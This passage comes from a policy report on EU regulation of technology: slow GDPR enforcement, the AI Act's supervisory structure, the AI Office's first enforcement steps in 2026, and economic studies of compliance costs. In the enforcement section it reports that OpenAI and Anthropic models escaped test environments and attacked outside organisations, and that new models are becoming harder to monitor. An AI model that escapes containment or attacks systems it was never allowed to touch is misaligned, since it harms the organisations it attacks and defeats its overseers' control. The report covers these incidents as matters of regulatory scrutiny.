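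The DPC defends its record mainly by citing the fines it has imposed. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, Helen Dixon, then the Irish commissioner, said in 2023 that her office had concluded 17 large inquiries the previous year and imposed more than €1 billion in fines, two-thirds of the European total. By January 2026, authorities across Europe had imposed €7.1 billion in fines, according to DLA Piper. Ireland imposed €4.04 billion of that, including eight of the ten largest fines. Nine of those ten were against large technology companies.

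The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows how much those totals depend on a few cases. The DPC completed four large inquiries in 2025 and imposed €530.8 million in fines. All but €773,000 of that came from one decision, against TikTok for sending Europeans' data to China. The DPC also concluded 208 cross-border complaints, up from 145 in 2024, but Arthur Cox's *The Data Protection Commission's 2025 Annual Report* reports that it received 315 valid ones. New cases of every kind rose by 45%, and many complainants used AI to write longer, more complicated submissions.

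These totals count fines that regulators have imposed, which companies may not have paid. In Ireland a court must confirm a fine before the state can collect it. Luxembourg fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and a court there rejected Amazon's appeal only in March 2025. DLA Piper reported that the company was considering a further appeal.

The record therefore supports the complaint that enforcement is slow, but not the claim that the EU leaves large technology companies alone. A company can profit from a practice for years before a decision, and for several more while it appeals. Ryan doubts that a lack of money is the main cause of the delays, since Ireland's data protection budget was already among Europe's five largest in 2022.

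### Deadlines from 2027

The EU has responded with a law on procedure, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* explains that national authorities had followed different procedural rules, which hindered their cooperation. For example, one authority might accept a complaint that another considered incomplete.

The regulation came into force on 1 January 2026, but it covers only cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement*. Complaints must contain the same information everywhere. Authorities must resolve simple cases within 12 months and more complex ones within 15, although they can extend the 15-month deadline, according to Mondaq's *Looking forward to GDPR enforcement*. They can also close a complaint early if the violation has stopped, unless the complainant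 objects.

Common deadlines should help with complaints that sit for years in a regulator's files. They would have done much less to shorten the Facebook case, because they do not bind courts. The regulation also keeps the lead authority, so Ireland will still handle cases against most of the largest companies. Early closure could make the practice Ryan criticises more common, in which a company fixes one person's problem and avoids a ruling that would protect everyone else.

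### Who supervises AI

The AI Act divides supervision between the Commission and the member states. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, calls this a hybrid model and contrasts it with the GDPR's reliance on national authorities. The AI Omnibus gave the AI Office some additional work (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

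| What needs supervision | Who supervises it |
|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | AI Office |
| AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model | AI Office |
| AI systems within very large online platforms and search engines | AI Office |
| Most other AI systems, including most high-risk systems | National authorities |
| AI systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor |

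This removes the Irish bottleneck for general-purpose models. OpenAI cannot change its supervisor by moving its European headquarters, and the AI Office does not have to negotiate a draft decision with dozens of other regulators. But enforcement for these models depends on that one office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission also negotiates trade with the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. The GDPR, by contrast, requires data protection authorities to be completely independent of governments.

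National authorities will supervise most high-risk systems, but without a one-stop-shop, so a slow authority in a company's home country cannot block the rest of Europe. They will use the EU's system of market surveillance, in which inspectors check products that are already on sale. If Spanish inspectors find that a recruitment tool breaks the rules, they can restrict it in Spain even if its maker has its headquarters elsewhere. They then notify the Commission and the other member states. The other countries must take appropriate measures too unless somebody objects within three months, in which case the Commission decides.

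Uneven enforcement capacity is the GDPR fault that the AI Act is most likely to repeat. Member states had to name their authorities and a single point of contact by 2 August 2025. Marcelin found that in March 2026 the Commission's list still had contact points for only eight of the 27 countries. Some of the missing countries may have chosen an authority without completing the formalities, so the count measures readiness only roughly.

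Even the countries that met the deadline have organised supervision differently. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) finds that most gave the work to existing institutions. Some included their data protection authority and others left it out. In *EU countries see no easy fix to AI governance coordination challenge*, Bertuzzi (2026) reports that officials worried about inconsistent decisions and limited capacity, and saw no quick solution. A bank that uses the same credit-scoring system in ten countries could face ten authorities with different expertise. Because the high-risk rules were postponed, those authorities have until December 2027 to prepare.

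The AI Act also gives ordinary people, and organisations like noyb, less power to force a reluctant regulator to act. Under the GDPR, someone whose complaint goes unanswered can take the authority to court, as Schrems and noyb have done. Under the AI Act, anyone may complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority only has to take the complaint into account in its work. The AI Office has opened an online complaint tool for the AI systems it supervises, a separate channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a confidential one for whistleblowers. None of these routes gives the complainant a right to a decision.

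### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can go further and restrict a model in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Before giving such an order, it would normally hold a structured dialogue, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding. It can also fine providers for false or incomplete answers and for breaches of the main duties.

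The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, had found the AI Office very cooperative before August and saw the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The questions covered safety, security, copyright and transparency. Cornelißen notes that most of the requests went to companies that were not already in informal contact with the AI Office.

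By then, two incidents had given the Commission a more urgent case. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said the EU could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

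In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about these incidents, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October. The AI Office had judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission asked further questions about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

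As of 6 December, the Commission had neither opened formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic nor fined them. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

This is a quick start by the GDPR's standards. The DPC issued its first fine against a large technology company, €450,000 for Twitter, in December 2020, two and a half years after the GDPR took effect. But a request for information is a much easier step than a fine, and the harder legal questions are still open. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question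 of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be easier to make about a model the company was already selling in the EU.

Staffing is another constraint. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people in July. That is about one for each company that received a request in August. The DPC had 295 staff at the end of 2025, though it also handles thousands of individual complaints. The AI Office can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, and the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI in September.

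Those numbers matter because the Act relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several AI policy groups and researchers urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about things such as test results and computing power. Without that capacity, the AI Office could miss a dangerous model even if it processed documents promptly.

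If the Commission seeks a fine, it must follow rules that took effect on 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* explains that the company can see the file and reply in writing to the preliminary findings. It can then challenge the fine directly in the EU courts, which avoids the national proceedings and referrals that took up years of the Facebook case. That route can also be slow. Intel's dispute over a €1.06 billion competition fine from 2009 lasted until 2024, when Intel won.

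## What the rules cost and why the EU has loosened them

Regulation costs companies money even if they are never fined. They hire lawyers, rewrite software, delete data and sometimes drop products. Economists have measured some of these costs for the GDPR, and politicians now cite their results in the debate over the AI Act.

### Four studies of the GDPR

The most dramatic result concerns phone apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. The store lost about a third of its apps by the end of 2018, and launches of new apps fell by 47%. In the paper's model, the lower launch rate reduces consumer surplus, the value users get from apps beyond what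 they pay, by 32% in the long run.

Janßen and colleagues admit that their study has no real control group. They compared developers in the EU with developers in six other countries, including India and Japan. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of the EU developers' apps disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in the other countries. They conclude that the GDPR affected developers everywhere, but the figures fit a cause unrelated to Europe equally well. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that the apps disappeared because Google was clearing outdated and low-quality apps from its store on a large scale for the first time. The total number of apps in Apple's store, where the GDPR also applied, did not drop similarly.

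The evidence on new apps is stronger. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up cannot explain. In Janßen and colleagues' survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. The GDPR probably discouraged new apps, but the study does not establish that it removed a third of the existing ones.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked how more than 27,000 leading websites used outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, the sites' use of vendors fell by 15% for EU visitors. Sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained relative share. The overall changes had faded by the end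 of 2018, but the effect lasted among advertising vendors, which regulators scrutinised most.

For start-ups, the main evidence is on venture capital. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021) compared investment in young technology firms in the EU with that in the United States and the rest of the world. Their data covered deals from 2014 to 2019, according to their summary for Competition Policy International. After May 2018, European firms attracted fewer deals and less money relative to the others, and the effect was largest for new firms, data-related firms and those selling to consumers. An early draft put the relative fall at 17.6% in the number of deals and 39.6% in the amount per deal, according to MediaPost's *GDPR Has Chilling Effect On EU Tech Funding*.

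Relative figures like these can overstate Europe's loss. If an American fund moves $1 million from a Berlin start-up to one in Boston, the EU loses $1 million but the gap between the EU and the US widens by $2 million. Some investment probably did shift this way. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, by Jia, Jin and colleagues, found that American investors made fewer deals in the EU after the GDPR took effect, and that investors turned to ventures closer to home.

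*Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) looked beyond technology companies. It used a cloud-computing provider's records on tens of thousands of firms from 2015 to 2021 to compare firms operating only in the EU with similar firms operating only in the United States. (One of the four economists works at Microsoft, which sells cloud computing.) Two years after the GDPR took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing relative to the American ones.

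The economists then estimated what price increase would make firms behave this way, and concluded that the GDPR had made data 22% more expensive. Data accounts for only 23% of what firms spend on data and computing together, so the combined cost rose by 3.9%. Total production costs rose by 0.62% in software, 0.16% in services and 0.08% in manufacturing, which adds up to €18.1 billion a year across the EU firms in those industries.

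### The value of privacy and the burden on small firms

None of the four studies puts a value on the privacy that people gained. Janßen and colleagues found that apps became less intrusive, partly because of an existing trend, but did not include this in their estimate of consumers' losses. Demirer and colleagues treat reduced data storage as a sign of higher costs. Yet the GDPR requires companies to keep no more data than they need, which also limits how much can be stolen in a breach.

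The annual cost of €18.1 billion is about €40 for each of the EU's 450 million residents. If the average resident values the GDPR's protections at more than that, the benefits exceed this part of the cost. The figure leaves out costs to multinational companies and any lost innovation, so the true threshold is probably higher. Economists have no reliable way to tell whether the benefits exceed the full cost, because people often say they value privacy highly and then give up their data for small rewards.

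The evidence is clearer that the costs fall more heavily on small firms. Demirer and colleagues found that data costs rose less for larger firms. A company with ten times the sales does not need ten times as much legal advice, so the same duties take a larger share of a small firm's income. Johnson and colleagues add that when a privacy law makes websites cut back on vendors, they may favor the large ones because their products are better.

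### What the AI Act might cost

These results apply only partly to the AI Act. Almost every organisation handles personal data, but the AI Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk systems and the largest models, so its cost to the whole economy should be smaller than the GDPR's. A company that makes high-risk systems may still pay more than it does under the GDPR, because it has to test, document and assess each system.

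Small firms will probably be at a disadvantage again in high-risk uses such as recruitment software. The strictest rules for general-purpose models, however, apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and developers that can afford such training can usually afford a compliance team. *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) cites a count of 12 developers that have probably passed this threshold, seven of them American and one European.

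A sudden wave of withdrawals is also less likely than it was under the GDPR, because the high-risk duties will not apply to most systems already on the market unless their design changes. This exemption protects established companies and puts more of the cost on newcomers, so economists should look for an effect on launches rather than withdrawals.

Estimates of the total cost rest on assumptions, because the high-risk duties do not yet apply. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, predicted that the Commission's proposal would cost Europe €31 billion over five years, assuming that the rules would add 17% to spending on AI. Researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank that had helped produce the underlying cost data for the Commission, objected that the 17% applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies with none of the required practices in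 place.

Nagrath gives no total cost in an article ITIF published in September 2026, but argues that American companies will bear most of the burden because they supply most of the AI that Europeans use. Nagrath also argues that fines could exceed a company's revenue from the product involved, using the example of Microsoft, which has $281.7 billion in annual revenue and a projected $13 billion from AI. A fine of 7% of annual revenue would be $19.7 billion, more than the projected AI revenue, but the ceiling for most violations is 3%, or about $8.5 billion, which is less. Companies that comply with the Act pay no fines, so these figures do not measure the cost of compliance. Large American technology companies help fund ITIF, so it has an interest in presenting the Act as a burden on them.

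*"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025), commissioned by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, draws on 15 interviews and a workshop with companies and civil society groups. Most participants supported the Act's aims. The companies complained of overlapping rules, duplicate paperwork and missing guidance, and some spoke of avoiding high-risk products or of sceptical investors. Others saw compliance as a competitive advantage. The German AI Association, a trade body, supported the study and opened its network to the researchers. Interviews can show what companies find difficult, but 15 cannot show how common a problem is or what it costs.

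### Whether regulation explains Europe's lag

The political argument is about competitiveness as well as compliance costs. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, published a report on the subject for the Commission. He found that only four of the world's 50 largest technology companies were European and partly blamed regulation, counting about 100 EU laws focused on technology. In a speech a year later, he said the GDPR had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with American ones. That is close to the estimate by Demirer and colleagues, but he did not mention their finding that total production costs rose by less than 1%.

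Anu Bradford disagreed in a 2024 article, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, and blamed four other causes. Differences in language and national law make it hard for a start-up to expand across Europe. Investors have less money for risky companies. Bankruptcy law is harsher than in the United States, where individuals can often clear their debts within months; a 2019 EU directive allows up to three years for entrepreneurs. Finally, the United States attracts more of the world's skilled workers and founders.

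The two overlap more than their supporters suggest, since Draghi also criticises fragmented markets and scarce capital. According to his report, the EU raised 5% of the world's venture capital and the United States raised 52%.

The timing supports Bradford's account of the main causes of the lag. Google, Amazon and Facebook became dominant under Europe's earlier, milder privacy law, long before the GDPR took effect in 2018. In 2024, the year before the AI Act's duties for notable models began, the United States produced 40 such models and Europe produced three, according to Stanford figures cited by Nagrath. Britain has kept most of the GDPR and attracts more venture capital than any EU country, although it was already ahead before 2018.

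The venture capital study supports Draghi on the narrower point that regulation probably widened an existing investment gap somewhat. Investment in European start-ups fell further behind in May 2018, and Europe's languages and bankruptcy laws cannot easily explain the timing because they did not suddenly change then. Loosening regulation might help some start-ups, but it would not give Europe the capital or the unified market that both Draghi and Bradford say it lacks.

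### What the AI Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to both laws. Parliament approved the AI Omnibus less than seven months later, on 16 June 2026, by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The final law postpones the high-risk rules and reduces several duties, but it is stricter in places than the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

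| Subject | Commission's proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Start of high-risk duties | Depends on when standards are ready, with latest dates | Fixed dates |
| Training staff to understand AI | Governments encourage it; no general duty for companies | Companies must take measures to support it |
| Systems in sensitive areas that the provider considers low-risk | No registration | Simpler registration |
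| AI in machinery | Stays under the AI Act's full high-risk rules | Moves mainly to machinery law |

The AI Omnibus also extends some of the Act's concessions for small businesses to companies with fewer than 750 employees. It narrows the definition of a safety component, so that AI in a regulated product does not become high-risk merely because it improves convenience or performance. But the law also tightens the Act by adding the ban on AI-generated sexual abuse material and giving the AI Office more power.

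### Where the GDPR amendments stand

The proposed changes to the GDPR have moved more slowly. Member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text cannot begin until Parliament also has a position, and it still had none in late October. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*.

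The most disputed proposal concerned the definition of personal data. For example, a hospital might replace patients' names with codes and send the records to a research company. Under the Commission's proposal, the company might not have to treat the records as personal data if it had no realistic way to identify the patients, even though the hospital could. Data protection authorities warned that this change would narrow the GDPR's reach. The member states rejected it, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

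The governments did accept new provisions for AI. White writes that their text would allow some use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and would clarify the legal grounds for training on personal data. It would also let websites measure their audience without asking for cookie consent.

### Cost, late standards and American pressure

The European Union's explanation for the AI Omnibus is that late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". Standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy, into tests that a company can run. The European standards bodies missed their original deadline of April 2025, so companies would have had to guess what would satisfy a regulator.

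Missing standards explain the postponement well, but not the permanent changes, such as softening the duty to train staff and extending small companies' concessions to larger ones. Those changes reflect a wider campaign to reduce the cost of regulation. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* lists ten packages in this campaign since February 2025, on subjects from farming to defence. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the whole digital package should save €5 billion by 2029. The Commission expected the AI Omnibus to save €297 million to €433 million, less than a tenth of that total.

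The United States was pressing the EU at the same time. In February 2025 the White House threatened tariffs in response to foreign fines and rules that hurt American technology companies. In August the EU and the United States promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". On 24 November, five days after the Commission's proposals, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. The Commission said its rules were not up for negotiation.

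American pressure explains little of what the AI Omnibus contains, though it may have made the Commission readier to act. The law did not delay the duties for general-purpose models, which mostly affect American developers, and it strengthened the AI Office's control over products that those developers build on their own models. In July 2025 more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had also called for a two-year pause. The proposed GDPR changes on AI training would do more for American companies, though Mistral would benefit too.

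### Useful simplification or a weaker model

Supporters of the AI Omnibus say that it makes the Act workable without changing its purpose. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) states that the main provisions and the risk-based approach remain. For machinery, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* keeps the protection by requiring the Commission to write the high-risk requirements into machinery law. This is a strong case for most of the changes, since companies and the public gain little from deadlines that companies cannot prepare for and checks that nobody knows how to carry out.

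The Commission did not prepare a full impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. But a 16-month delay to the rules for AI systems used in hiring and credit is more than a technical change for the people those systems reject. The delay also penalises companies that spent money to comply on time, and gives others a reason to wait and lobby for another delay.

The case for the GDPR amendments is weaker. Helen McEntee, the Irish foreign minister, argued that they would simplify the rules while maintaining high standards (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Sweden's main business federation complained that the governments had gone "in completely the wrong direction" by abandoning needed simplification (Svenskt Näringsliv, *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). Privacy campaigners object to what remains,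 and noyb's *AI* (2026) says the governments' text creates "massive loopholes for AI". Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* accepts the need to simplify but finds that only a few of the Commission's data proposals would do so, while more would work against its own aims.

Workers could lose the GDPR's right to see their data as a practical tool, which Uber drivers have used to defend their employment rights. *Digitaler Omnibus* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data protection.

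Loosening the AI Act could increase its de facto Brussels effect, because companies are more likely to apply a rule worldwide when compliance is cheap. However, the protections that spread would be weaker. Loosening also creates a problem for foreign legislators, because the text they might copy keeps changing. Brazil's privacy law, for example, defines personal data much as the GDPR does. If the member states had accepted the Commission's narrower definition, countries that followed Europe's example could have ended up with stricter rules than Europe.
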